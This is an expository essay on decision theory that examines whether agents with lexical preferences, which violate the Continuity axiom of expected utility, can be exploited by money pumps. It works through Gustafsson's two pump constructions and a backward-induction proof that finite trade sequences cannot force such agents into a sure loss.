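# The Money Pump for Continuity: Can Agents Who Break the Archimedean Axiom of Expected Utility Be Exploited?

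## What the continuity axiom says and how preferences can break it

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, a rational agent chooses as if it had assigned each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The theory follows from a few axioms about preferences. One of them, Continuity (also called the Archimedean axiom), rules out treating some outcomes as infinitely more important than others. Philosophers often defend such axioms with money-pump arguments, in which a series of offers would lead anyone who breaks the axiom to pay for something they could have kept for free. Such an argument is unusually hard to find for Continuity.

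*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) introduces the axiom with an example from the economist Armen Alchian. Someone prefers two candy bars to one, and prefers either to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, for a chance at the second bar. These preferences violate Continuity, though they sound like ordinary prudence. Few people have them, since anyone who crosses a road to buy a second candy bar accepts a slightly higher risk of dying for it, but how common they are does not settle whether they are irrational.

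### Prospects and the four axioms

Gustafsson uses "final outcome" to mean a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Two candy bars for certain is a prospect, and so is a 99% chance of two candy bars with a 1% chance of death. XpY is the prospect that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. "X ≻ Y" means that the agent prefers X to Y, and "X ∼ Y" means that the agent is indifferent between them.

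For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms together yield expected utility theory:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent. It never finds two prospects simply incomparable.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every prospect Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
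- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ.

Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Continuity requires that, however bad Z is, the agent would give up a certain Y for a gamble between X and Z if the chance of Z were small enough, even if not zero. It also requires that, however good X is, the agent would keep Y if the gamble's chance of X were small enough, even if not zero.

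An agent with ordinary utilities meets both demands. Suppose death has a utility of 0, one candy bar 1,000,000 and two candy bars 1,000,001. A gamble with probability p of two bars and otherwise death is then worth 1,000,001 × p, which exceeds 1,000,000 once the risk of death falls below 1 in 1,000,001. If death is made worse, that threshold moves closer to zero but never reaches it. In general, the agent is indifferent between Y and XpZ when p equals (u(Y) − u(Z)) / (u(X) − u(Z)), and this fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever u(X), u(Y) and u(Z) are real numbers in descending order. The person in Alchian's example has no such threshold, so no assignment of real numbers fits their preferences.

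"Continuity" refers to several different conditions, and Uyanik and Khan (2022), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, stress that none of them is standard. A common alternative, Mixture Continuity, says that the set of probabilities p at which XpY is at least as good as Z and the set at which Z is at least as good as XpY are both closed, meaning that each contains its limit points. Continuity only requires one mixture better than the middle prospect and one worse, whereas Mixture Continuity forbids a sudden jump in preference at any probability. Given Completeness and Transitivity, Mixture Continuity is the stronger condition. Alchian's example violates it too, because one candy bar is at least as good as the gamble for every p below 1, but at p = 1 the gamble is two candy bars, which are better than one.

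Some theorists doubt that Continuity belongs in a theory of rationality. In *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) report a suspicion that economists adopted the axiom more for mathematical convenience than because it describes how people behave. Convenience would be a poor reason to call anyone irrational, so a defender of Continuity needs an independent argument against people who violate it.

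### Four kinds of violation

Suppose an agent has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C. Gustafsson sorts the ways of breaking Continuity into four:

- The optimist prefers ApC to B for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Any chance of A, however slim, is worth giving up B for.
- The pessimist prefers B to ApC for every p strictly between 0 and 1. No risk of C, however slight, is worth running for A.
- An agent with a tie is indifferent between B and ApC for some p, and yet either no gamble between A and C is better than B or none is worse.
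- An agent with a gap finds B and ApC incomparable for some p, and again either no gamble between A and C is better than B or none is worse.

Gustafsson defends Continuity last, so he can rely on the other three axioms. Completeness directly rules out preferential gaps, but ruling out ties takes a slightly longer argument.

Suppose that B ∼ ApC for some p. Transitivity implies A ≻ C. For a slightly higher probability q, AqC and ApC differ only on a slice of probability of size q − p, where AqC gives A and ApC gives C. Since A ≻ C, Independence implies AqC ≻ ApC. The same reasoning with a slightly lower probability r implies ApC ≻ ArC. Since the agent is indifferent between ApC and B, Transitivity then implies AqC ≻ B ≻ ArC, as Continuity requires. So an agent who satisfies Transitivity and Independence cannot violate Continuity here if they are indifferent between B and some mixture of A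 and C.

That leaves the optimist and the pessimist. Alchian's candy-bar lover is a pessimist. Someone who would give up any sum of money for any chance of eternal life, however small, is an optimist.

### Lexical expected utility

Both agents can be clear-headed and consistent, following a simple rule that gives each prospect a two-part score. Suppose an agent cares about saving lives and about money, but no amount of money makes up for even the smallest loss in expected lives saved. It scores each prospect by expected lives saved and expected dollars. It compares prospects by lives first, and by dollars only if the expected lives saved are exactly equal. Such preferences are called lexical because dictionaries order words in a similar way, by first letter and then by second letter when the first letters match.

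If this agent must choose between a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving one life, which scores (0.001, 0), and a certain million dollars, which scores (0, 1,000,000), it takes the chance. It does so because 0.001 is more than 0, and the second numbers matter only when the first are tied. The agent would prefer the same chance of saving a life plus five dollars, which scores (0.001, 5), to the chance alone, because the first numbers are tied and 5 is more than 0.

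Of the four axioms, these preferences violate only Continuity. They are complete and transitive because dictionary order puts all pairs of numbers in a single ranking. They also satisfy Independence. Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion p, multiplies every difference between their scores by p, so the same prospect is still ahead on the first entry where they differ.

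The example also shows that optimism and pessimism are more closely related than they look. When the choice is among saving a life, $1,000 and nothing, the agent is an optimist, since any chance p of saving the life scores (p, 0) and beats (0, 1,000). Now consider three other prospects:

| Prospect | Expected lives | Expected dollars |
|---|---|---|
| X: a coin flip between saving a life and $1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
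| Y: a coin flip between saving a life and nothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Z: nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But XpZ scores (0.5p, 500p), which is worse than Y on lives for every p below 1, so the agent will not accept any risk of Z to move from Y to X. This makes it a pessimist about these three prospects. In *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, Nakamura (2000) splits the Archimedean axiom into an upper half, that some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and a lower half, that some mixture is worse. He proves that the two halves hold or fail together for any agent whose preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy Independence. An agent who is a pessimist about one trio of prospects is therefore an optimist about some other trio, and vice versa.

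The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that any agent who gives up Continuity but keeps the other axioms still ranks prospects by expected utility, but the utilities are vectors (lists of numbers) that the agent compares lexically. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the theorem as an equivalence: preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence if and only if some lexical expected utility of this kind represents them. Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which the list has one entry.

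The theorem requires Independence to hold for indifference as well as for strict preference, so that X ∼ Y implies XpZ ∼ YpZ. Nakamura lists this as a separate axiom, and Gustafsson has a money-pump argument for a version of Independence that covers both. Blume and colleagues explain that with n possible outcomes, fewer than n entries in the list always suffice, so Alchian's three outcomes need at most two. With infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be infinite.

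For the candy bars, the two entries can be the probability of survival and the expected number of bars. One bar for certain scores (1, 1). Two bars with a one-in-a-billion risk of death score slightly less than 1 on survival and nearly 2 on bars, so they rank lower because survival is compared first. Blume and colleagues take a similar example from the economist John Chipman, in which an investor first minimises the probability of ruin and then, among gambles with equal probability of ruin, maximises expected wealth. Chipman also describes an optimistic counterpart, who first maximises the probability of reaching a target level of wealth. Shakerinava and colleagues propose the pessimistic structure for artificial agents trained by reward, postulating an unsafe outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a prospect worse than every safe one.

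A single number can replace the list if the number system is rich enough. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove that any complete preferences meeting a certain standard of coherence have a utility in an ordered extension of the real numbers. Such an extension can contain infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. A dollar would then be worth an infinitesimal fraction of a life. So critics of lexical preferences cannot object that they defy calculation, and any fault in these preferences has to show up in what they lead an agent to do.

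### What a money-pump argument must show

The losses in a money pump need not be monetary. Gustafsson calls a prospect a souring of X if it is just like X except that it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about, and a sweetening of X if it is just like X except that it is certainly better in some such respect. For an agent who cares about pennies, two candy bars minus a penny is a souring of two candy bars. Gustafsson assumes that whenever an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some souring of X, perhaps a tiny one, to Y. Without this assumption, an agent could escape every pump by never being willing to give anything up. The assumption resembles Continuity, but it concerns how much an agent would give up, while Continuity concerns how its preferences respond to changes in probability.

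The classic target is an agent with cyclic preferences, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Suppose it holds A and knows that an exploiter will offer to swap A for A⁻, then for B, then for C, making each later offer only if the agent refuses the one before. A⁻ is a soured (worse) version of A that the agent still prefers to B. The agent reasons backward from the last offer, where it would accept C because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A⁻ and B, so the agent takes A⁻, even though it could have kept A by refusing all three offers.

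A money pump shows that an agent is irrational only if the agent knows what is coming, since better-informed people can take advantage of anyone. In the more familiar story, the exploiter offers one trade at a time, from A to C to B and back to A for a fee, and an agent who foresees the fee can stop at C. In the version with three offers, the agent knows everything the exploiter knows, looks ahead correctly, and still pays, so only its preferences can be at fault.

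Gustafsson's normative premise is the Principle of Unexploitability. If a rational agent knows what decision problem it faces, and could keep X by refusing all of an exploiter's offers, then it does not follow a plan that leaves it with a souring of X that it likes less than X. He also assumes that if preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because whether an agent is rational should not depend on whom it happens to meet. So these preferences can't be defended on the grounds that nobody is likely to meet such an exploiter.

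The standard requires the agent to end up worse off however chance turns out, because a souring is certainly worse than the original. This requirement matters a great deal for lexical preferences. Gustafsson finds arguments that meet the standard for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but for Continuity he finds only what he calls "almost" a money-pump argument.

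## Gustafsson's two constructions, step by step

Gustafsson builds one decision problem for each of the two remaining types of violator. The Lexi-Optimist Pump is for agents who will pay for any chance of a supreme good, and the Lexi-Pessimist Pump is for agents who will pay to remove any chance of a supreme evil. In both, the agent pays the same sum however small the chance is.

### Turning a preference into a price

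The size of the payment comes from two principles. Unidimensional Continuity of Preference is Gustafsson's name for the earlier assumption that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers some souring of X to Y. Unidimensional Continuity of Dispreference is the corresponding assumption that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers X to some sweetening of Y. Someone who prefers tea to coffee would presumably still choose the tea if it cost a penny more, or if the coffee came with a penny. The principles are "unidimensional" because the souring or sweetening changes only one thing the agent cares about, such as money.

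Neither principle is biased against lexical preferences. For example, an agent may put expected lives before expected dollars. If it prefers one prospect because that prospect saves more expected lives, it will still prefer that prospect with a dollar taken away. If it prefers one prospect because it pays $10 and the other pays $4, it will still prefer the first with $3 taken away.

The principles fail for someone who cares only about things that come in indivisible units. If an agent prefers two cents to one and nothing smaller than a cent exists, no souring of two cents is still better than one cent. Gustafsson suggests a probabilistic substitute, which requires only that the agent accept some chance of the souring. For example, a coin flip between two cents and one cent is still better than one cent for certain. The exploiter then collects only some of the time, but still risks nothing.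 The substitute is closer to the disputed axiom than the original principles are, because it also concerns how preferences respond to probabilities, but a lexical agent can satisfy it.

### The Lexi-Optimist Pump

Suppose that an optimist prefers A to B and B to C, and prefers ApC to B for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The derivation takes two steps:

1. The agent prefers B to C, so by Unidimensional Continuity of Dispreference there is a sweetening C⁺ with B ≻ C⁺ ≻ C. Let ε be the amount by which C⁺ is better than C, say in dollars.
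2. The agent prefers ApC to B and B to C⁺, so by Transitivity it prefers ApC to C⁺, for every p.

B is no longer needed. The order of the steps matters because the preference for B over C fixes ε before any probability is introduced, so the same ε works for every p.

Gustafsson then relabels the outcomes so that the agent's starting point has a plain letter and a minus sign marks a payment. The old C⁺ becomes C, the old C becomes C⁻, and the old A becomes A⁻. The result of the second step is now A⁻pC⁻ ≻ C, for every p. He also adds a new A, which is A⁻ with the ε put back.

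The decision problem has a single choice. The agent holds C, and an exploiter offers it a chance q of A for a payment of ε. If the agent refuses, it keeps C. If it accepts, it gets the lottery A⁻qC⁻, which yields A⁻ with probability q and C⁻ otherwise. The agent prefers this lottery to C whatever q is, so it accepts even when q is so small that it will almost certainly end up with C⁻, which is C minus ε.

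Suppose the supreme good is saving a life and the agent has $5. The exploiter offers a one-in-a-million chance that a life is saved, for $5. Keeping the money scores (0, 5) and paying scores (0.000001, 0), so the agent pays. In 999,999 cases out of a million, it loses the $5 and gets nothing in return.

An ordinary agent might buy that chance too. If it values a life at $10 million and money in proportion to its amount, a one-in-a-million chance of saving one is worth $10 to it, and $5 is a bargain. The two agents part ways when the chance gets smaller:

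| Chance of saving a life | Most the ordinary agent would pay | Lexical agent's score if it keeps $5 | Lexical agent's score if it pays $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 | (0, 5) | (0.000001, 0) |
| 1 in a billion | 1 cent | (0, 5) | (0.000000001, 0) |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001 cents | (0, 5) | (0.000000000001, 0) |

The ordinary agent stops paying $5 once the chance of saving a life falls below one in two million, but the lexical agent keeps paying however small the chance gets. At one in a trillion, it pays $5 trillion per expected life saved.

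### The Lexi-Pessimist Pump

A pessimist also prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B to ApC for every p strictly between 0 and 1. This time the price comes from the gap between A and B:

1. The agent prefers A to B, so by Unidimensional Continuity of Preference there is a souring A⁻, worse than A by some amount ε, with A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B.
2. The agent prefers A⁻ to B and B to ApC, so by Transitivity it prefers A⁻ to ApC, for every p.

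No relabelling is necessary. The agent starts with AqC, where q is close to 1, and the exploiter offers to replace it with A for a payment of ε. If the agent accepts, it gets A⁻ for certain. It accepts however close q is to 1, and so however small the risk of C already was.

Suppose Alchian's candy-bar lover values a second candy bar at a dollar. They have two bars and a one-in-a-million risk of sudden death, and can pay 50 cents to remove the risk. They prefer two bars minus 50 cents to one bar, and one bar to two bars with any risk of death, so they pay. In 999,999 cases out of a million, they would have lived and eaten both bars anyway, and are now 50 cents poorer. They would still pay 50 cents if the risk were one in a trillion.

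The ordinary agent of the previous section has utilities of 0 for death, 1,000,000 for one bar and 1,000,001 for two. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility to it, it would also pay 50 cents to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, because removing that risk is worth about a dollar. It wouldn't pay 50 cents to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, because removing that is worth only about a tenth of a cent.

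### The Principle of Limit Unexploitability

Neither agent ends up with a souring of what it started with. The optimist gets some chance of A and the pessimist loses some chance of C, so the ordinary Principle of Unexploitability does not apply. Gustafsson replaces it with the Principle of Limit Unexploitability, which applies to an agent that knows what decision problem it faces, could keep X by refusing all of an exploiter's offers, and prefers X to X minus a fixed amount ε. If such an agent is rational, it does not follow a plan that is arbitrarily likely to leave it with X minus ε.

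"Arbitrarily likely" is a slightly awkward condition, because q is a definite number in any one trade. Whatever q is, an ordinary agent who valued a life highly enough would also pay the $5, so it is hard to see how a single purchase could break the principle. The natural reading is that an agent breaks it by being disposed to pay the same ε in every trade of this form, however small q gets.

The optimist's case fits the principle directly, because the agent keeps C if it refuses and almost certainly gets C⁻ (C minus ε) if it accepts.

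The pessimist's case fits less well. By refusing, the agent keeps the gamble AqC, so X must be AqC and X minus ε must be A⁻qC⁻. But accepting gives the agent A⁻ for certain, which it likes much better than A⁻qC⁻. Gustafsson points out that AqC is arbitrarily likely to result in the same final outcome as A, and concludes that the pessimist violates the principle. That follows only if we compare the two options separately for each chance event. Suppose a lottery draw decides whether the holder of AqC lives or dies. On nearly every draw, the agent gets A by refusing and A⁻ by accepting. This comparison is sensible, but it uses more information than prospects contain. A prospect specifies only how likely each outcome is, not which draws lead to it.

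This problem can be avoided because, as Nakamura's theorem implies, every pessimist is also an optimist about something else. Suppose the candy-bar lover holds a coin flip between one bar and death. For 50 cents, an exploiter offers a one-in-a-million chance of replacing the coin flip with one bar for certain. Accepting raises the probability of survival from 0.5 to 0.5000005, so the candy-bar lover accepts. In 999,999 cases out of a million, they still face the same coin flip, with 50 cents less. The loss is certain only if they care about money even if they die, perhaps for the sake of their heirs. This is a Lexi-Optimist Pump, and it fits the principle as Gustafsson states it.

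The same trick works for any pessimist about A, B and C. Let D be a coin flip between B and C, and let E be a coin flip between A and C. The agent prefers B to E, because it prefers B to every gamble between A and C. It prefers E to D by Independence, because it prefers A to B. It remains to show that it prefers BqD to E for every q strictly between 0 and 1:

- BqD gives B with probability (1 + q)/2, and otherwise C.
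- E gives A with probability 1/2, which is the same as a probability of (1 + q)/2 of facing a further gamble that gives A with probability 1/(1 + q) and otherwise C. If the agent does not face the further gamble, it gets C.
- The two prospects therefore differ only in whether the agent gets B or the further gamble between A and C. A pessimist prefers B to any such gamble, so by Independence it prefers BqD to E.

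The agent is therefore an optimist about B, E and D. Gustafsson already relies on Independence, so the Lexi-Optimist Pump is enough to deal with both kinds of agent, and the imperfect fit of the Lexi-Pessimist Pump doesn't weaken his argument.

### The premises

Gustafsson's full argument for Continuity relies on six requirements of rationality:

- Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps.
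- Transitivity, which both pumps use, as does the argument against ties.
- Independence for strict preferences, which he needs only to rule out ties.
- Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, which sets the pessimist's price.
- Unidimensional Continuity of Dispreference, which sets the optimist's price.
- The Principle of Limit Unexploitability.

He also assumes that both pumps are possible situations, and that preferences are irrational in every situation if they force an agent into irrationality in one. He calls the second assumption the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. If an agent violates Limit Unexploitability only by paying ε at every q, this assumption must be extended slightly to cover a range of possible situations taken together.

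Gustafsson concedes that Limit Unexploitability may be less plausible than the original Principle of Unexploitability, though he still finds it compelling.

### A single trade

Each pump consists of one offer, which the agent accepts or refuses, so some of the best-known replies to money pumps do not apply.

Foresight would not stop the agent from making this trade. The agent already knows the price and the probability, no later offer depends on its answer, and it wants to trade. The argument therefore avoids the objection that an agent with foresight would see the trap coming and stop in time. For the same reason, it doesn't need backward induction, the method of predicting one's later choices and taking them into account in earlier ones.

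Another reply appeals to resolute choice, which means sticking to an adopted plan even when one would otherwise choose differently. An agent with cyclic preferences could plan to refuse all three of the exploiter's offers, stick to that plan, and keep A for free. Gustafsson thinks this reply fails for other reasons, but it also doesn't help against the Lexi-Optimist Pump. The only plans there are to pay and not to pay, and the optimist prefers the prospect of paying, so it would resolve to pay.

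Sequences of choices matter indirectly, because Gustafsson's defence of Independence uses backward induction, at least at choices the agent can reach without having done anything irrational. The defence also uses Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational does not depend on parts of the decision problem the agent can no longer reach. Defenders of resolute choice reject this principle, so they may also reject Independence, and with it Gustafsson's way of ruling out ties. But his derivations of the two pumps do not use Independence, so a resolute optimist would still have to explain why it pays $5 for a one-in-a-trillion chance.

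### Hammond's argument from continuous behaviour

Gustafsson notes that his pumps are similar in structure to an argument in the economist Peter Hammond's 1998 chapter "Objective Expected Utility" in the *Handbook of Utility Theory, Vol. I*. Hammond derives preferences from behaviour in decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events.

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, imposes three conditions on behaviour in decision trees. A person must have a rule for acting in every finite tree. The rule must recommend the same acts in the remaining part of a tree whether that part is treated as a separate tree or as part of the whole. The rule may depend only on the available consequences, not on how the tree arranges the choices that lead to them. Hammond shows that anyone who meets these conditions acts on complete and transitive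 preferences that satisfy Independence, but not necessarily Continuity. His counterexample is a person who first maximises the probability of the best of three outcomes, and considers the probability of the second best only to break ties.

Hammond excludes such a person by adding a fourth condition, that behaviour be continuous as probabilities change. The condition applies to a sequence of decision trees that differ only in their probabilities, where those probabilities approach a limit. If an act is acceptable in every tree from some point on, it must also be acceptable in the tree with the limiting probabilities.

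The optimist breaks this condition. It pays $5 for any chance q of saving a life, however small, but refuses when q is zero, because the $5 would then buy nothing. The 1992 version does not strictly cover this case, because it requires every probability in the limiting tree to be above zero. But the same jump occurs when the agent chooses between saving a life with probability 0.5 + q and saving one with probability 0.5 while also receiving $5 for certain. It takes the higher probability for every q above zero, and the $5 when q is exactly zero. Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* also covers the original case, by deleting a branch of the tree when its probability reaches zero.

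In the same paper, Hammond concedes that for a single decision-maker the motivation for requiring that behaviour not jump is "not entirely clear", beyond mathematical convenience and a feeling that continuity is natural. He sees a better reason in game theory, where the existence of equilibria depends on it. Decades later, in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) derives Completeness, Transitivity and Independence from the requirement that a person avoid consequences they could have predicted they would regret. He still has to assume continuity separately to exclude lexicographic preferences.

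Gustafsson's pumps provide a reason of the kind Hammond found missing. The optimist keeps its $5 when the chance is exactly zero, but at any higher chance an exploiter can collect the $5 and almost certainly give nothing in return.

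## Why no series of trades produces a sure loss

Each of Gustafsson's two pumps gives the agent something for its money, even if it is only a one-in-a-trillion chance. No finite series of offers, however long, can guarantee that an agent with lexical preferences ends up worse off, provided the agent knows the series in advance.

### Working back from the last choice

Take any finite decision tree. A plan settles what the agent will do at every choice it might face, and each plan results in a prospect. Suppose that the agent's preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence (for indifference as well as strict preference), and that it works backward from the end of the tree, picking a best branch at each choice. It then ends up with a plan that it likes at least as much as every other plan in the tree. The proof also starts at the end:

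1. At a choice with nothing after it, the agent takes a branch that it finds at least as good as all the others. There are finitely many branches, so Completeness and Transitivity guarantee that one exists.
2. At a chance event, suppose that the tree continues along one branch with probability p and along another otherwise. The agent has already found best plans for the two branches, with prospects X and Y. Any other plans for them give prospects X′ and Y′ that are no better. By Independence, XpY′ is at least as good as X′pY′, and XpY is at least as good as XpY′. By Transitivity, XpY is at least as good as X′pY′. If there are more than two branches, the agent can improve them one at a time in the same way.
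3. At an earlier choice, the agent has already found a best plan for each branch. It compares these plans and takes the branch with the best one. Any other plan starts with some branch and then does no better than the best plan for that branch.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 leads back to the start of the tree, because the tree is finite.

Now suppose the agent could keep X by refusing every offer. Doing so is one of the plans in the tree, so the agent likes the plan it follows at least as much as X. It therefore cannot end up with a souring of X that it likes less than X. If X is a lottery, the agent also cannot end up worse off on every draw, because by Independence, replacing each outcome of X with a worse one makes the whole prospect worse.

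None of these steps uses Continuity. For the agent who puts expected lives before expected dollars, step 2 follows from arithmetic. Suppose the agent has a 0.1 probability of reaching a branch where it chooses between a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a life and $1,000. Taking the chance adds 0.0001 expected lives saved to the whole plan, and taking the money adds 100 expected dollars. So at the outset the agent prefers the plan to take the chance, and it still prefers the chance when it reaches the branch.

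An agent who violates Independence can lose this agreement between its earlier and later preferences, and Gustafsson's pump for that axiom exploits the conflict. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers BpC to ApC. It holds BpC, and the exploiter offers to leave for a small fee. If the agent refuses and the lottery gives it B, the exploiter will offer to swap B for A. The agent foresees that it would accept the swap, so refusing to pay would leave it with ApC. It prefers BpC minus the fee to ApC, so it pays, though it could have kept BpC for free by refusing both offers. A lexical agent who prefers A to B also prefers ApC to BpC, so it would not pay to prevent the swap.

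Shakerinava and colleagues prove a similar result for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states, possibly forever, and collects rewards. If the rewards are lists of numbers that the agent compares lexically, and later rewards count for less, some fixed rule for choosing actions is best from every starting state. The best rules are exactly those that pick a lexically best action in each state. Shakerinava and colleagues contrast this with a common alternative, in which the agent maximises one quantity subject to a limit on another. The best rule may then have to pick actions at random and may depend on where the agent starts. They trace the difference to Independence, which lexical preferences satisfy and the alternative violates.

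The restriction to finite trees matters, but it does not count against lexical preferences in particular. Gustafsson discusses an endless series of trades, each of which gives the agent a little more money. The agent can stop at any point and keep the money, but if it accepts every trade, it must return all the money and pay a penalty. Each trade looks good on its own, and there is no last choice from which to work backward, so even an agent who satisfies all four axioms seems bound to lose. Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require the agent to accept every trade, because an agent who expected to do so would see that it does better to refuse the first one. Both the puzzle and the reply apply to anyone who prefers more money to less.

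### Armstrong's post and its critics

Popular accounts often give the impression that money pumps support all of expected utility theory. Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, opens by claiming that people are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that they deviate from the axioms. The post then describes pumps that exploit violations of Transitivity and Independence, but it assumes Continuity, calling it "a technical assumption".

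A commenter objected that Armstrong had not explained why discontinuous preferences would make anyone vulnerable, and another agreed that discontinuity alone does not. A third defended Armstrong's description of the axiom, saying that it rules out only lexicographic preferences. That is roughly true, but it leaves open whether someone with such preferences can be exploited.

Armstrong then added that his results do not need Continuity if he restates Independence: whenever ApC is better than BpD, either A is better than B or C is better than D. In a comment, he more cautiously allowed that without Continuity an agent might satisfy Independence and still be open to a pump. The backward argument removes this doubt. Armstrong's restated condition is equivalent to step 2, which says that if A is no better than B, and C is no better than D, then ApC is no better than BpD. The commenters were right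 that *Money pumping* contains no pump for discontinuous preferences, and no pump of the kind Armstrong had in mind could work against them.

### An ordinary agent who makes the same choices

One reply in the same thread suggested that a continuous theory can usually approximate a discontinuous one so closely that the two look the same in almost all circumstances. For a finite number of prospects, the match is exact.

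Suppose an ordinary agent values a life at W dollars. It scores each prospect by multiplying expected lives saved by W and adding expected dollars, so its preferences satisfy Continuity. If two prospects save equally many expected lives, it chooses by expected dollars, as the lexical agent does. If they differ in expected lives, it agrees with the lexical agent as long as W times the difference in lives exceeds the difference in dollars. The two agents therefore agree on every pair of prospects on offer if W is larger than the biggest difference in expected dollars divided by the smallest nonzero difference in expected lives.

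For example, if the smallest difference in the chance of saving a life is one in a million and the largest sum at stake is $1,000, any W above $1 billion is enough, because a one-in-a-million chance of saving a life is then worth more than $1,000. If the lexical agent has a third value that breaks ties in both lives and dollars, the same method works in two stages. The first stage uses a weight to merge dollars with the third value, and the second gives lives a weight large enough to outrank the result.

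A finite tree contains finitely many plans, so some value of W makes the ordinary agent agree with the lexical agent at every choice in it. This gives a second proof of the negative result. An ordinary agent never chooses a sure loss, since paying a fee with certainty lowers its expected utility, so the lexical agent never chooses one either. Whatever an exploiter can get from the lexical agent with a fixed set of offers, he could also get from an ordinary agent who valued lives highly enough.

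The exploiter has to keep changing the offers to tell the two agents apart. The ordinary agent of the previous section, who values a life at $10 million, pays $5 for a one-in-a-million chance of saving one but not for a one-in-10-million chance, while the lexical agent pays for both. An ordinary agent who valued a life at $60 million would also pay for both, but would refuse at one in 100 million, where the chance is worth only 60 cents to them. An ordinary agent who values a life highly enough will pay $5 for any given chance above zero, but every ordinary agent refuses once the chance is small enough.

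A single choice can also distinguish a lexical agent from an ordinary one if it has infinitely many options. Suppose an agent can accept any risk r of death, including zero, and receive √r dollars for it. An ordinary agent who values its life at W dollars maximises √r − Wr, so its best risk is 1/(4W²). If W is $10 million, that is a risk of one in 400 trillion. Raising W makes the risk smaller but never brings it to zero, while a lexical agent who puts survival first accepts no risk.

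Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate a similar contrast with an agent that has to get past an unsafe region to reach a target. The agent takes a shortcut through the region if it minimises path length plus a weighted penalty for risk, but goes around if it follows the lexical rule of minimising risk first and length second. With a finite number of paths, a large enough penalty would always produce the same choice as the lexical rule.

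### Repeating the trade

In the classic money pump against cyclic preferences, the exploiter needs several trades because no single trade leaves the agent with a worse version of what it already had. This raises the question of whether repeated trades could also strengthen the case against lexical preferences.

Suppose the exploiter sells the lexical agent 100 separate chances of saving a life, at $10 each. The first chance is 0.001/2, the second is 0.001/4, and each later one is half the one before. The agent buys them all, for $1,000 in total, because each adds something to expected lives saved. The chances add up to slightly less than 0.001, so the probability that the agent gets anything in return is below 0.1%.

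The exploiter could get the same result as this series of trades with a single trade, by asking $1,000 for one chance of just under 0.001, which the lexical agent would also accept. The series makes the loss no larger and no more likely. It also cannot make the loss certain, because every trade has to include some chance of a return. If the exploiter offered nothing, the agent would keep its $10.

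The series does show more clearly where the lexical agent's spending becomes strange. An ordinary agent who values a life at $10 million would buy the first nine chances. The ninth is worth about $19.53 to this agent and the tenth only about $9.77, so it stops after spending $90 on 99.8% of the total chance on offer. The lexical agent spends another $910 on the remaining 0.2%, a chance of about two in a million. If the exploiter refused to split the set, the ordinary agent would pay $1,000 for all of it, because the whole set is worth nearly $10,000 to that agent. The two agents therefore differ only in the last 91 purchases, each of which is a small Lexi-Optimist Pump.

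If the exploiter instead repeats the same trade without lowering the chance, each repetition makes it more likely that the agent saves a life. After buying a million independent one-in-a-million chances at $5 each, the agent has spent $5 million and has about a 63% probability of having saved at least one life. The exploiter can keep the loss almost certain over a long series only if the chances shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay small.

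### Stochastic Leximin

Gustafsson gives his own example of preferences that violate only Continuity and cannot lead to a sure loss. They follow a rule called Stochastic Leximin, and he cites Kacper Kowalczyk's unpublished manuscript "Pumping Discontinuity" (2020) in support. An agent following this rule compares two prospects by finding the worst outcome whose probability differs between them, and prefers the prospect in which that outcome is less likely. If every outcome has the same probability in both, the agent is indifferent. The rule treats outcomes as the same if the agent is indifferent between them.

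The published definition has "greater" where it should evidently have "smaller". It ranks X above Y when the worst outcome on which they differ has a *greater* probability in X. This would rank certain death above a certain candy bar, since death is the worst outcome on which the two differ. "Greater" would be correct if the comparison started from the best outcome and worked down, but that rule would be a leximax, and Gustafsson's name for his rule shows that he means to start from the worst.

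The corrected rule breaks Continuity just as Alchian's candy-bar lover does, because death is the worst outcome and any risk of it decides the comparison. The rule satisfies Independence, as lexical expected utility does, because mixing shrinks the differences between prospects without reversing any. It is also complete and transitive if the agent's ranking of final outcomes is. The backward argument therefore applies, and an agent who follows the rule cannot suffer a sure loss. This holds even if the agent treats every sum of money as a separate outcome, although no finite list of utilities could then represent its preferences.

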